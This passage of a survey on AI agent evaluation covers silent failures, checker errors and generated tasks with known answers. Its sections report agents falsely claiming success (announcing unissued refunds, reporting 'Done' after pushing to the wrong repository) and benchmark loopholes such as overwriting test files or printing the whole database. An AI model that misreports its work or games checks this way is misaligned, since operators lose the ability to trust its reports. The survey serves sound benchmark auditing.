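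The engineer and the grader agreed on 83% of the 81 parts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.64. The researchers had aimed for at least 0.8 and reached 0.87 only after excluding the bracket task. On the other tasks, the engineer overturned three of 18 silent failures. Accepting those corrections would lower the overall silent failure rates to 12.8% for single-shot and 2.6% for tool use.

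The grader had also passed some work that should have failed. An early version did not check hole depth, and passed an 8 mm plate whose four holes stopped after 5 mm. The researchers added stricter checks and regraded 519 stored attempts, including some from earlier runs. Eighteen verdicts changed from pass to fail, and none from fail to pass. Seventeen of those 18 were silent failures, more than a third of the 48 silent failures in the set.

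The one-way result is not evidence that the grader is fair to agents, because stricter checks were unlikely to turn a fail into a pass. The engineer's audit is better evidence of fairness because it covered every silent failure in the main results. But it included only 25 of the 317 passing parts, so it could easily have missed wrong parts that the grader still accepts.

The exact tolerances mattered much less. Halving every tolerance changed no verdict. Most of the silent failures were gross errors, such as a missing recess or a hole in the wrong place.

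### Five runs and one misreading

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) studied coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agent submits a patch (a set of code changes), and the project's own tests determine whether it resolves the bug. Mehta ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks. The submit rate is the share of runs that produced a patch, and the resolve rate is the share of runs whose patch passed the tests. Subtracting the resolve rate from the submit rate gives the share of runs that ended with a wrong patch.

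| Model | Submit rate | Resolve rate | Wrong patch | Tasks wrong on all five runs | Silent semantic failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 32% | 7 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 56% | 19 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 20% | 4 | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 81% | 33 | 80% |

GPT-5 has the best submit rate and Gemini the worst, but Gemini resolved more bugs.

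The last column is Mehta's own measure. A task counts as a silent semantic failure for a model if the model submitted a patch on all five runs and none of the patches worked. The rate is

SSFR = (5 × number of such tasks) / (number of runs that did not resolve the bug).

For GPT-5, this is 5 × 19 = 95 of its 139 failed runs, or 68%. The formula leaves out a wrong patch if another run solved the same task. But GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, so all 139 failures looked like finished work. A submitted patch only implies success, whereas the CAD agents had to claim it explicitly.

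People tend to treat consistency as a sign of reliability, so Mehta focuses on tasks that a model always gets wrong. All five GPT-5 runs failed on 19 of the 50 tasks. If each run had an independent 56% chance of failing, all five would fail on only two or three. For almost every task, either all the runs succeeded or none did.

Part of the explanation is that some bugs are harder than others, but the agents also tended to repeat particular misreadings. One bug report for the astronomy package Astropy described how adding a certain kind of array to a table silently converted the array to another type. The solution was to remove the conversion, a four-line change, but Claude kept the conversion and added a warning. Claude submitted a patch on all five runs, and none of the patches resolved the bug. GPT-5 misread the report in the same way.

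Repeating a run is a good way to detect random slips, because five runs are unlikely to make the same slip by chance. It doesn't help when the error has a cause the runs share, such as the wording of the report or the model's habits in interpreting it. An operator who compared the five Astropy patches would have found that they agreed, much like the 29 Argo-Bench runs that returned the same wrong count.

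Mehta calls the wrong patches for a task "nearly identical", which overstates how similar their text is. Their average overlap ranged from 0.18 to 0.39 depending on the model, where 1 means identical. Patches from different tasks averaged 0.01, but patches for the same bug would resemble each other more than that whether or not they worked. Across all tasks, including those the models solved, the averages covered almost the same range, from 0.13 to 0.42. An operator could therefore learn little from similarity about whether the patches were correct.

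Mehta also tried to prevent misreadings. Asking the agents to explain the bug before editing raised GPT-5's resolve rate only from 44% to 46% and left Claude's at 65%. Asking GPT-5 to write a failing test first cut the tasks on which it consistently submitted wrong patches from 19 to 16, but its resolve rate stayed at 44%. An agent that has misunderstood a bug report will probably write a test for the wrong behaviour. The CAD agents did better, perhaps because their measurements came from outside the agents.

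In a separate experiment on ten of the tasks, Mehta fixed the bug before the agent started and gave the agent the original bug report. The right response was to notice that the bug was gone and submit nothing. All four models edited the already correct code in most of their 50 runs, at rates from 60% for GPT-5 to 90% for the highest. The bug report may have encouraged the agents to change something, and an unnecessary edit is not always harmful. Still, an operator who monitored only submissions would have counted all these edits as finished work.

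### False success and the judges that miss it

Advani analysed 9,876 existing runs from tau2-bench, in which agents handle customer service for a simulated airline, shop and telecom company. A program checks whether the company's final records match what the customer's request required. The eight models failed 1,730 times. In 616 of these failures (36%), the agent claimed success in its last message, for example by announcing a refund that it had not issued. Advani found these claims by searching for phrases such as "successfully" and "has been", and a human check of 100 of them confirmed 92.

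*GAUGE* (2026), a study of how well evaluators judge customer-service agents, gives an example from the same benchmark. A simulated customer asked the agent to change all pending T-shirt orders to a small purple v-neck. The agent reported that both modifications were complete, but one of the orders had not changed. The customer was satisfied, and a human panel rated the conversation 5.5 out of 7.

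The 616 false successes were only 6% of all runs, because the agents usually succeeded. They made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and shop settings but 3% in the telecom setting, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that such checks may discourage false claims. But only one setting had them, and it produced only 15 false successes, so some other difference could equally explain the lower share.

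Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email, payments and music. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so their claims can be checked without interpreting language. Excluding two architectures that recorded success every time they finished, agents recorded success in 75.8% of the failed runs that had a recorded status. Agents in the remaining architectures recorded success 2,014 times and were wrong 1,425 times, so only 29% of their success claims were correct. The models were old ones such as GPT-4o, so these figures are a poor guide to current agents.

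Companies often have another language model read the transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench and measured their AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. No judge scored above 0.65, even when given the full task requirements. On AppWorld, where the judges had to separate false successes from admitted failures, the best score was 0.54.

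The judges tended to accept confident closing messages. A simple classifier that Advani trained on the words in those messages scored 0.83. If a company could review only 10% of runs, using the classifier to pick them would catch 72% of the false successes, while using the best judge would catch 13%. But half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms, and it performed much worse when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on shop runs, or the reverse.

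Newer models are better at the related task of reporting what they did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the record of what the agent did. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. In one case from a collection where users had challenged such claims, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent its changes to the wrong repository.

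When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and records and simply asked it to find such claims, it caught 60% of them. When they told it what kinds of error to look for and had it compare each claim with the record, it caught 87%, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Advani's judges were older models and had to assess the whole task at once, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the model and how much from the method. A judge that relies on the agent's record will have trouble catching an error that leaves no sign there. If an agent misreads a specification and then tests its work against the misreading, the record may contain no contradictions.

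### Insecure code that passes its tests

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) uses the term silent failure differently, to mean code that runs and passes its functional tests but is insecure, whether or not the agent claimed success. The researchers gave 150 programming tasks to seven agent frameworks, all using GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 valid traces. Automatic security checks flagged 252 patches that had passed the tests, and the researchers confirmed 170 of them by hand.

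In one task, the agent had to repair a program that built a system command from outside input, which could let an attacker run other commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the patch passed. In 48% of the confirmed cases, the agent left out a necessary protection, as in this task. In 21%, it added a protection that was incomplete or easy to bypass, and in 31%, the repair introduced a new vulnerability.

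Some of the frameworks included a reviewer, but it rarely objected to the insecure code. On 26 tasks, three or more frameworks produced the same type of vulnerability, accounting for 107 of the 170 cases. Because all the frameworks used the same model and similar prompts, agreement among them is no more reassuring than agreement among Mehta's repeated runs.

These cases also show that whether a failure counts as silent depends on what the checker covers. The insecure patches are successes if the checker runs only the functional tests, but they are silent failures by the CAD definition if it also covers security and the agent claimed to have finished.

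### Why the rates cannot be pooled

It would be convenient to average these results into one estimate of how often agents fail silently, but the studies count different things.

| Study | Sign of success | Evidence of failure | Rate | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodrigues and colleagues | Agent writes "DONE" | Part fails a geometry check | 14.1% single-shot, 3.2% tool use | All attempts |
| Mehta | Patch on all five runs | No patch passes the tests | 16–80%, depending on model | Failed runs |
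| Advani, tau2-bench | Wording of last message | Records are in the wrong state | 36% | Failed runs |
| Advani, AppWorld | Status of "success" | App data are in the wrong state | 76% | Failed runs with a status |
| Bai and colleagues | Patch passes functional tests | Reviewer confirms a vulnerability | 17% | Valid traces |

Changing only the denominator can change a rate several times over. The 22 single-shot silent failures in the CAD study are 14% of all attempts, 18% of the valid parts that agents claimed were finished, and 39% of the failed attempts. Advani's 36% becomes 6% as a share of all tau2-bench runs.

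Even with the same denominator, the studies would not be comparable, because they used different models and tasks. Bai and colleagues chose some tasks to find more examples of rare failures, so their 17% does not estimate how common such failures are, even for GPT-4o-mini.

All of these tasks were checkable, but most were not generated. Rodrigues and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, and the bugs in SWE-bench come from real projects. The results are therefore good evidence that an independent check can reveal failures that an agent's report conceals, but not that generated tasks would reveal the same failures.

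A single bracket accounts for 13 of the 31 silent failures in the CAD study, a weakness that a task generator could help with. Rodrigues and colleagues plan to produce variants of each task with different dimensions in the next version, mainly so that agents cannot rely on memorized designs. This would give them many brackets instead of one, but if they kept the same wording, every bracket would still have two possible depths.

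## When the checker itself is wrong

A known answer reveals a silent failure only if both the answer and the checker are right. In the CAD study, the ambiguous bracket was a problem with the answer, and the unchecked hole depths were a problem with the checker.

A checker can accept a wrong result, which is a false pass, or reject a right one, which is a false fail. Developers easily mistake a false fail for a weakness of the agent. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) lists 28 checker defects that its researchers found while building a set of programming tasks, including 24 that caused false fails and two that caused false passes. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case.

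Ground truth is verifiable when the task determines which results are right and a checker can tell them from wrong ones. To test a checker, an evaluator needs results whose correctness is known by other means. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built several such results for each customer-service task in tau2-bench. The checker had to accept the reference solution and an "equivalent" that added a harmless step. It had to reject a run that did nothing and a "near-miss" that left out one step or slightly changed one value. A checker that sorts all of these correctly may still misjudge a result that nobody thought to try.

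### What each kind of check certifies

The simplest check compares the agent's answer with a stored one, such as 18,212.10 in the invoice task. A match shows that the answer is correct, but not how the agent got it. The comparison works well for a number in a stated format but less well for text, because a correct answer can be written in many ways. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, failed an agent that had correctly picked out five book recommendations. A looser check, which accepts any response containing the stored answer, can pass agents that should fail. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that on a few tasks in tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, an agent could pass by printing the entire database.

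When a task requires changing a database or files, the checker can compare their final state with the expected one. This catches an agent that announces a refund without issuing it. The checker should also examine records that should not have changed, and accept every end state that satisfies the request. An agent may still break a rule and reach a correct end state by luck. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 tau2-bench runs with perfect scores and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them. Some violations were minor, such as writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message.

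An end-state check also depends on the simulated tools working. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, audited 34 data-changing tools in four benchmarks and confirmed seven defects. In MedAgentBench, which simulates a health-record system, the software reported each change as "accepted and executed successfully" but never altered a record. The benchmark's designers had described this simplification in their paper, but the grader treated the message as evidence, so a pass shows only that the agent sent the right request.

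A checker that measures properties of the result, as the CAD study's geometry program did, can miss errors in anything it doesn't measure. In Agents' Last Exam, another agent benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found a checker for a data-processing task that compared five totals but did not check which customer each transaction belonged to. It gave full marks even when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer".

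A checker for code usually tests what the program does, since two differently written programs can do the same thing. It runs the agent's program on chosen inputs and compares the output with that of a trusted program or with expected values. A match shows only that the program is correct on those inputs. For example, if a function is supposed to turn negative numbers into zero and leave the rest alone, a function that always returns zero would pass a test that uses only negative numbers. KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its test inputs but not their shape or layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the share of programs judged correct by 31 percentage points.

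An engineering design or a scientific theory may not have one correct form, but a checker can run it in a simulator and measure how well it performs. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) tests an agent's proposed physical law by running its equation from new starting conditions and comparing the predicted motion with the true motion. A pass shows only that the design or theory performs well under the simulated conditions. It may still fail under other conditions, and a physical design may also fail because the simulator doesn't resemble the real world.

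A formal proof can cover every possible input, but whoever writes the specification can still make a mistake. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write provably correct software, therefore also accepts proofs that its specification is contradictory or that no program could satisfy it.

### From error rates to a corrected score

Let *p* be the share of runs whose results are right. Let *a* be the false pass rate, the share of wrong results that the checker passes, and *b* the false fail rate, the share of right results that it fails. Right results contribute *p*(1 − *b*) to the pass rate and wrong results contribute (1 − *p*)*a*, so

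observed pass rate = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

Suppose an agent is right on 40% of runs, and the checker has *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.05. In 100 runs, the expected counts are:

| | Checker passes | Checker fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right result | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Wrong result | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

The observed rate, 44%, is only four points too high, because the two false fails offset some of the false passes. But 6% of all runs, or 14% of the passes, are failures that the benchmark counts as successes. If the agent also claimed success on those runs, they are silent failures that the benchmark missed.

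An evaluator who knows the error rates can solve the equation for *p*:

*p* = (observed pass rate − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

In the example, this gives 0.34/0.85 = 0.40. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' work.

The correction is unreliable when 1 − *a* − *b* is close to zero, because the checker then passes right and wrong results at nearly the same rate. If *a* and *b* are both 0.45, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in *p*.

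Correcting the success rate is also unsafe when the error rates come from only a few examples. Suppose the evaluator estimated *a* = 0.10 because the checker passed two of 20 results known to be wrong. The 95% confidence interval for *a* runs from about 1% to 32%, so the corrected success rate could be anywhere from 19% to 46%, even if the other numbers are exact. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the two error rates for a set of film recommendations was estimated from only three examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. A judge that almost never reports a failure causes a similar problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for transaction agents, concludes that a reported failure rate near zero gives no information about the true rate.

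Finally, *a* and *b* have to hold for the agent being scored. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing error rates from one model for another assumes that the judge treats both alike. Correct average rates may still not be enough if the errors follow a pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a related correction, used in training models, that failed even with the true error rates when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes.

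### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of validity that a benchmark can lack. Outcome validity means that a pass indicates success at the task, and both false passes and false fails undermine it. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Broken websites and shortcuts can both violate this condition.

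UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* is based on a study of 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of problems. Of its 43 items, 20 concern outcome validity, with separate items for each kind of check, 10 concern task validity, and 13 concern reporting. Under the checklist, designers should, for example, keep the ground truth where the agent cannot reach it, supply a reference solver, and report the score of an agent that does nothing.

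The researchers applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and ran experiments to confirm the problems they found. Seven benchmarks had flaws in outcome validity, seven in task validity, and all ten in reporting.

The do-nothing agent exposed one of the best-known flaws. Some tau-bench tasks are impossible on purpose. For example, a customer may ask to change a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow to be changed. The agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged, but an agent that returns an empty response also leaves it unchanged, so it passes. Such tasks made up 38% of the airline section and 6% of the retail section. The do-nothing agent therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

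This also shows why a single false pass rate can mislead. On the impossible tasks, the checker passes every agent that does nothing and fails any agent that wrongly changes the ticket, so *a* depends on the kind of mistake an agent tends to make.

The problem persisted in the benchmark's successor, tau2-bench. Zhang and colleagues tested 146 of its airline and banking tasks and found that a do-nothing run passed the database comparison on 24 of them. On 23 of those, it got full marks because nothing else counted towards the score. On another 33 tasks, the checker rejected the do-nothing run but accepted at least one near-miss. Advani's count of false successes relied on pass/fail results from the same benchmark, so it is probably too low.

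In SWE-Lancer, agents could overwrite the file containing the tests and score 100% without doing any real work. CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications, checked the database log for a command that pauses the database. An agent could pass by including the command in a query, even if the database never ran it. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this flaw alone inflated scores by 32.5 points.

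Some errors counted against the agents. OSWorld tests agents on desktop software, and 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section had stopped working because the websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 points.

### Computer-use agents: checking the failures

Dong and colleagues investigated false fails more systematically in a July 2026 audit of 150 published runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, including the screenshots. Two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure.

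| Benchmark | What the checker examines | Failures audited | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | Answer, web address and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | Database records and fields | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | Text of the answer | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

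In total, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong: 10.7% were false fails and 4.7% came from broken tasks. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, agents ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that no longer worked.

The 95% confidence interval for the overall figure is 10.4% to 22.0%, but who reviews the runs and what evidence they see add further uncertainty. Among the 104 runs that everybody reviewed, one model marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, while one human group marked 20.2%. Without screenshots, one of the two models found 8 false fails instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

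The 10.7% figure is the share of failed runs that were correct, whereas *b* is the share of correct runs that the checker failed. Assuming no false passes, this figure implies that *b* is 30% if a benchmark's pass rate is 20%, but under 3% if the pass rate is 80%. The audit also provides no estimate of *a*, because Dong and colleagues did not examine any runs that had passed.

### Robot manipulation: errors in both directions

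In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (November 2026), Song, Zhang and colleagues audited three benchmarks in which simulated robots handle objects, looking for both kinds of error. They call a false pass a "phantom success" and a false fail, where credit is wrongly withheld, a "silent failure". The CAD study uses "silent failure" in almost the opposite sense.

Designers often confirm that a checker accepts an expert demonstration, but a trained robot may stop halfway or finish the job differently. The researchers had a language model compare each task's instruction with its checker's code and propose situations where the checker's result would not match the instruction. The model then built these situations in the simulator and ran the original checker on them. A second model, which did not see the code, judged from images of the scene whether the robot had carried out the instruction.

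Of 568 proposed situations across 142 tasks, 183 produced the predicted verdict. After the visual review and removing duplicates, 61 defects remained in 49 tasks. Forty caused false passes and 21 caused false fails. Two people independently confirmed all 61 and found no real defects in a sample of 50 rejected candidates. The audit doesn't establish how many defects the first model's proposals missed.

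The researchers sorted the defects by cause:

- Missing condition (17 defects): one checker passed a robot that lifted a bottle but never shook it, as the instruction required.
- Proxy signal (16): some checkers read the command to open the gripper instead of the position of its fingers, so an object could count as placed while the robot still held it.
- Unstated requirement (15): one checker demanded that two bottles end up at the centre of the table, although the instruction only said to pick them up.
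- Loose geometry (10): a straw lying across the rim of a cup counted as being inside it.
- Success that doesn't last (3): a stack of blocks passed while it was toppling.

The researchers repaired the checkers and rescored runs by existing robot policies (the trained models that control the robots). Scores fell by about 3 to 4 points on the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark and rose by 1 to 9 points on RoboDojo. At most 9.1% of any policy's verdicts changed, and the rankings stayed the same. Errors on some individual tasks were much larger than the average. On a bell-pressing task, one policy's success rate fell from 95% to 20% because its gripper usually stopped above the bell, while another policy kept all its successes.

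The rescored runs also show why error rates measured on one agent may not suit another. LingBot-VA, a strong policy, originally passed 93.1% of its RoboTwin episodes. The repaired checker overturned 3.3% of those passes, or about 3.1% of all episodes. LingBot-VA actually failed only 10% of episodes, so the original checker had passed about 31% of its failures, compared with about 8% for a weaker policy, π0.5. Correcting LingBot-VA's score with π0.5's error rates would have raised it from 93% to about 95%, whereas the repaired checker gave 90%. Strong policies may come closer to success when they fail, which would make their failures harder to detect.

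### Programs and model judges

A language model can grade answers that are too varied for a simple comparison. Advani's judges, which had no answer key, often missed false claims of success. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving judges an answer key helps.

The researchers generated 3,808 office tasks, each with a known sequence of tool calls. They created three levels of difficulty by making the request vaguer while keeping the correct calls the same. Five models proposed calls for the tasks, and a program scored each proposal on the choice of tools, their arguments, their order and how much of the request they covered. Six model judges then scored the same four aspects, both with and without seeing the correct sequence. Alignment with the program is 100% when all the judges' scores match the program's.

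Every judge agreed less with the program as the requests became vaguer, and agreement fell about 1.5 times as fast when the judge had no answer key. Verma and colleagues report that on hard tasks without a key, all six judges reached a common ceiling of 77–82% agreement, regardless of their size. Agreement depended heavily on which model's work the judges were grading, ranging from 69–73% for the weakest model's proposals to 83–85% for Llama-3.3-70B's. One reason is that the instructions told judges to give full marks by default. When the researchers changed the default to half marks, agreement on the weakest model's work rose by 5.6 points, which suggests that the judges had been passing bad proposals.

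The answer key improved some judges but lowered GPT-5.4's alignment by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. The researchers think these judges relied too heavily on the key and penalized acceptable alternatives. To test this, they gave Gemini the key to a different task. On hard tasks, its alignment on one model's work was 78.9% with either the right or the wrong key, and 84.6% with none. A judge that simply followed the key should have done much worse with the wrong one, so perhaps the presence of any key changed how Gemini scored.

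The program makes mistakes too, so a judge can have low alignment with it even when the judge is right. A person who checked 120 hard tasks agreed with 92.7% of the program's scores overall but only 82.5% of its scores for arguments, where it penalized extra arguments that the person considered acceptable. The judge that best matched the program was not the one that best matched the person.

Programs that check answers are at least consistent. MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, uses a model as its judge. Zhang and colleagues had the judge grade the same answers twice with its randomness setting at zero, and its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks. Its instructions allowed numerical errors of up to 5%, but it failed answers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed answers that were 6% off on 40. A program would apply that limit exactly. The judge also rejected correct paraphrases on 47 tasks,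 though a program that compares text would probably have rejected more.

A model can also write the checking program, and *Veritas* mainly studies such checkers. They were usually too strict. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, checkers generated by the researchers' own system correctly failed 97% of do-nothing runs but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Model-written checkers therefore need to be tested on known right and wrong results, just like any others.

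### Right results without good grounds

Even a perfect checker may certify less than its users assume, because an agent can give a correct answer without finding evidence for it. In *EVIDENT*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied this with 220 tasks on live English and Korean websites. For each task, people listed the facts an agent would need to see to justify an answer.

A model judge then applied three increasingly strict standards. Task success means that the answer appears to satisfy the request. Evidence success also requires the listed facts to have appeared on the agent's screen, and grounded success requires what the agent saw to support the answer's main claims. These are the results for four of the six agents on the 70 English tasks:

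| Agent | Task success | Evidence success | Grounded success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Claude | 80% | 57% | 36% |
| GPT | 70% | 61% | 51% |
| MolmoWeb-8B | 57% | 51% | 46% |

Claude came second on task success but fell behind MolmoWeb, a small open model, on grounded success. In one case, an agent asked to recommend a course never left Coursera's landing page. It recommended a Google course as suitable for beginners, apparently from memory.

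The recommendation may have been good. Nam and colleagues did not separately establish whether the unsupported answers were true, so it is unknown how many of the answers in the gap between task success and grounded success were right. The judge also missed some visual evidence, although when three people reviewed 27 Gemini runs it had marked as lacking evidence, all three agreed with it in 25 cases.

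Whether an unsupported right answer should pass depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. A test of web research should fail an agent that gives today's price from memory, because the same method may give a wrong answer tomorrow. The case for failing the agent is weaker when the fact is stable, since the user may need only the answer.

Changing the facts makes it harder for an agent to succeed from memory. Chauhan's benchmark, Synthetic Universes, pairs each familiar physical law with an altered version, such as gravity that weakens with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2. The agent receives measurements without being told which kind of system they come from, and has to propose an equation. One check tests whether the equation predicts motion in unseen data, and another tests whether it matches the law that generated the data.

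In 20 trials with altered laws, the agent's equation passed the prediction test eight times and matched the true law five times, but did both only twice. All five equations for drag (the resistance that slows a moving object) passed the prediction test, but only one had the right form. In one of these trials, the agent's analysis suggested that drag grew with speed to the power 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but the agent submitted the familiar law, in which drag is proportional to speed, because it was simpler. That law's error on new starting conditions was 0.084, just under the limit of 0.10.

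The test was probably too easy to separate the two laws. Doubling the speed doubles the drag under the familiar law and triples it under the altered one, so a test over a wider range of speeds should have exposed the difference. The results were reversed for gravity. The agent found the right form in four of five trials but passed the prediction test only once, possibly because small errors in its numbers accumulated over several orbits.

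These are early results from one agent, with only 23 of 60 planned trials attempted. Only two of the completed trials used the familiar laws, so Chauhan does not claim that prior knowledge caused the mistakes. One of the altered worlds was also unreliable because it contained an unintended regularity that agents kept finding. Still, the drag trials show that an equation can pass a prediction test without being the right law. That test may be enough for an engineer who needs predictions only within the tested range, but the second check is needed to tell whether the agent discovered the law. It is possible here because the generator recorded the law it used.

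## How a generator builds a task whose answer it already knows

A generator chooses the answer first and then builds the task around it. For example, a program can plant a duplicate invoice among hundreds of documents with one line of code. An agent may take hours to find the duplicate, but the program has the answer without searching. Benchmark designers usually start with the task instead, and need someone to solve it to get an answer to grade against. This takes expert time, and the expert may make the same mistakes as the agent.

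### From a hidden state to a task

A generator is a function with two inputs and three outputs:

*G*(*s*, *θ*) = (*x*, *y*, *C*)

Here *s* is the seed, *θ* the settings, *x* the task that the agent receives, *y* the ground truth and *C* the checker. The program uses *s* and *θ* to draw a hidden state *z*, a complete description of the situation behind the task. It computes *y* from *z* and separately turns *z* into the documents, websites or databases that make up *x*, which is all the agent sees.

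For a task that asks how much a company owes its suppliers, the program could look like this:

```
function generate(seed, settings):
    rng        = random_numbers(seed)
    genuine    = draw_invoices(rng, settings.total)
    duplicates = copy_some(genuine, settings.duplicate_amounts)
    truth      = sum(genuine)
    files      = write_documents(shuffle(rng, genuine + duplicates))
    task       = files + "What do we owe, counting each invoice once?"
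    checker    = (answer -> answer == truth)
    return task, truth, checker
```

The program computes the answers before it writes any documents, so a document that is hard to read cannot change the answer key, but it can make the key unfair. Suppose the edge of a scanned page cuts off the invoice number. The program has recorded that page as a duplicate, but nobody could distinguish it from an invoice for a second genuine order of the same amount. The method therefore works only if the input *x* contains enough information to determine the answer *y*. It also fails if *x* gives *y* away, for example in a file name.

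Changing the seed produces a new instance with the same settings, for which no agent can have memorized the answer.

### Six duplicate invoices

Suppose the genuine invoices total 100,000 and the program duplicates six of them, worth 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200. The invoices now total 106,300. The agent reports that it reviewed every invoice, removed four duplicates together worth 5,400, and found a total of 100,900.

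A manager who reads this report will see nothing wrong, because the four duplicates are real, the subtraction is correct, and the total is less than 1% too high. The agent may even seem especially careful because it caught some duplicates. To find the error, the manager would again have to redo the agent's job.

The checker catches the error because 100,900 is not 100,000. If the agent made no other mistake, the excess of 900 also identifies the duplicates it missed. The duplicate invoices are for 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200, and only the 100 and the 800 add up to 900.

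This works for any excess because each planted amount is larger than all the smaller ones combined. Each of the 64 possible combinations of missed duplicates, including none, gives a different total. If the six duplicates were worth 1,050 each, they would still add up to 6,300, but an excess of 2,100 would show only that the agent had missed two of them.

An agent could also report 100,900 if it missed the 100 and 1,600 duplicates and discarded both copies of the 800 invoice instead of one. If the amounts tripled instead of doubling (100, 300, 900 and so on), each combination of these mistakes would give a different total, because each amount would be more than twice the sum of the smaller ones.

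A series of round amounts might also stand out and help the agent find the duplicates. A better generator would draw irregular amounts for all the invoices, compute the total for every combination of missed duplicates, and draw again if any two totals were equal.

Real errors can sometimes be traced to their cause in the same way. In Argo-Bench, 29 runs returned a wrong count that exactly matched the number of reports in the company's warehouse, which showed where the count came from. *ExtractBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, uses this approach deliberately. When its designers tested early versions of their generated documents, they computed the answer a simpler reading would give, where they could, and checked whether it explained the errors.

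The amounts can also reflect how much an error matters. In their generated company accounts, Theodoro and Theodoro score an agent's audit using the fines set by Brazilian law. An agent that misses one defect with a large fine may therefore score worse than an agent that misses several with small fines.

### Grading more than the final answer

Many tasks end in a report with several findings, which is harder to check than a single total. The designer can write the grading criteria, or rubric, as a template with blanks, such as "Does the report identify invoice {number}, for {amount}, as a duplicate?" The generator fills in the blanks with the values it drew. For the invoice task it would produce six criteria, and a new seed would produce six different ones that match the new documents.

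A person or a language model can use such a rubric to grade the report against specific facts rather than on a general impression. The judge may still misread the report, and a bug in the generator will affect every rubric it fills in. A designer who wrote each rubric by hand would have more chances to notice a mistake.

A generator can also record what evidence the agent needs. *FinRCA-Bench* (Ghawate, 2026) has 2,250 generated cases in which a system must explain why a company's payment records and bank records don't match, or recognize that nothing is wrong. The evidence is spread over 14 linked tables, such as invoices, approvals and payments. Ghawate injected a known failure into 1,500 of the cases. For each failure, the benchmark includes a private list of the records needed to establish the cause.

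Ghawate then gave the same language model records from two search methods. A search for similar text found 0.83% of the required records on average, and the model named the correct cause in 2.05% of cases. A search that followed the links between transactions found 77.70% of the records, and the model named the correct cause in 72.44% of cases. Without the list of required records, an evaluator might have blamed the first result on poor reasoning. The list also showed that the second search had missed some of the required evidence in 254 of the cases the model answered correctly.

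### Simulating a world and keeping a log

If a task depends on a long history, the generator can simulate the history and log it. *MEMARENA* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) does this to test the memory of personal assistants. It simulates 15 days in the lives of 50 people, each with a personality, a schedule and a circle of friends. Their conversations with one another and with their assistants total 10.3 million tokens. The simulator controls who learns what. For example, everyone hears about a public holiday, but only the people at a dinner know what they discussed there.

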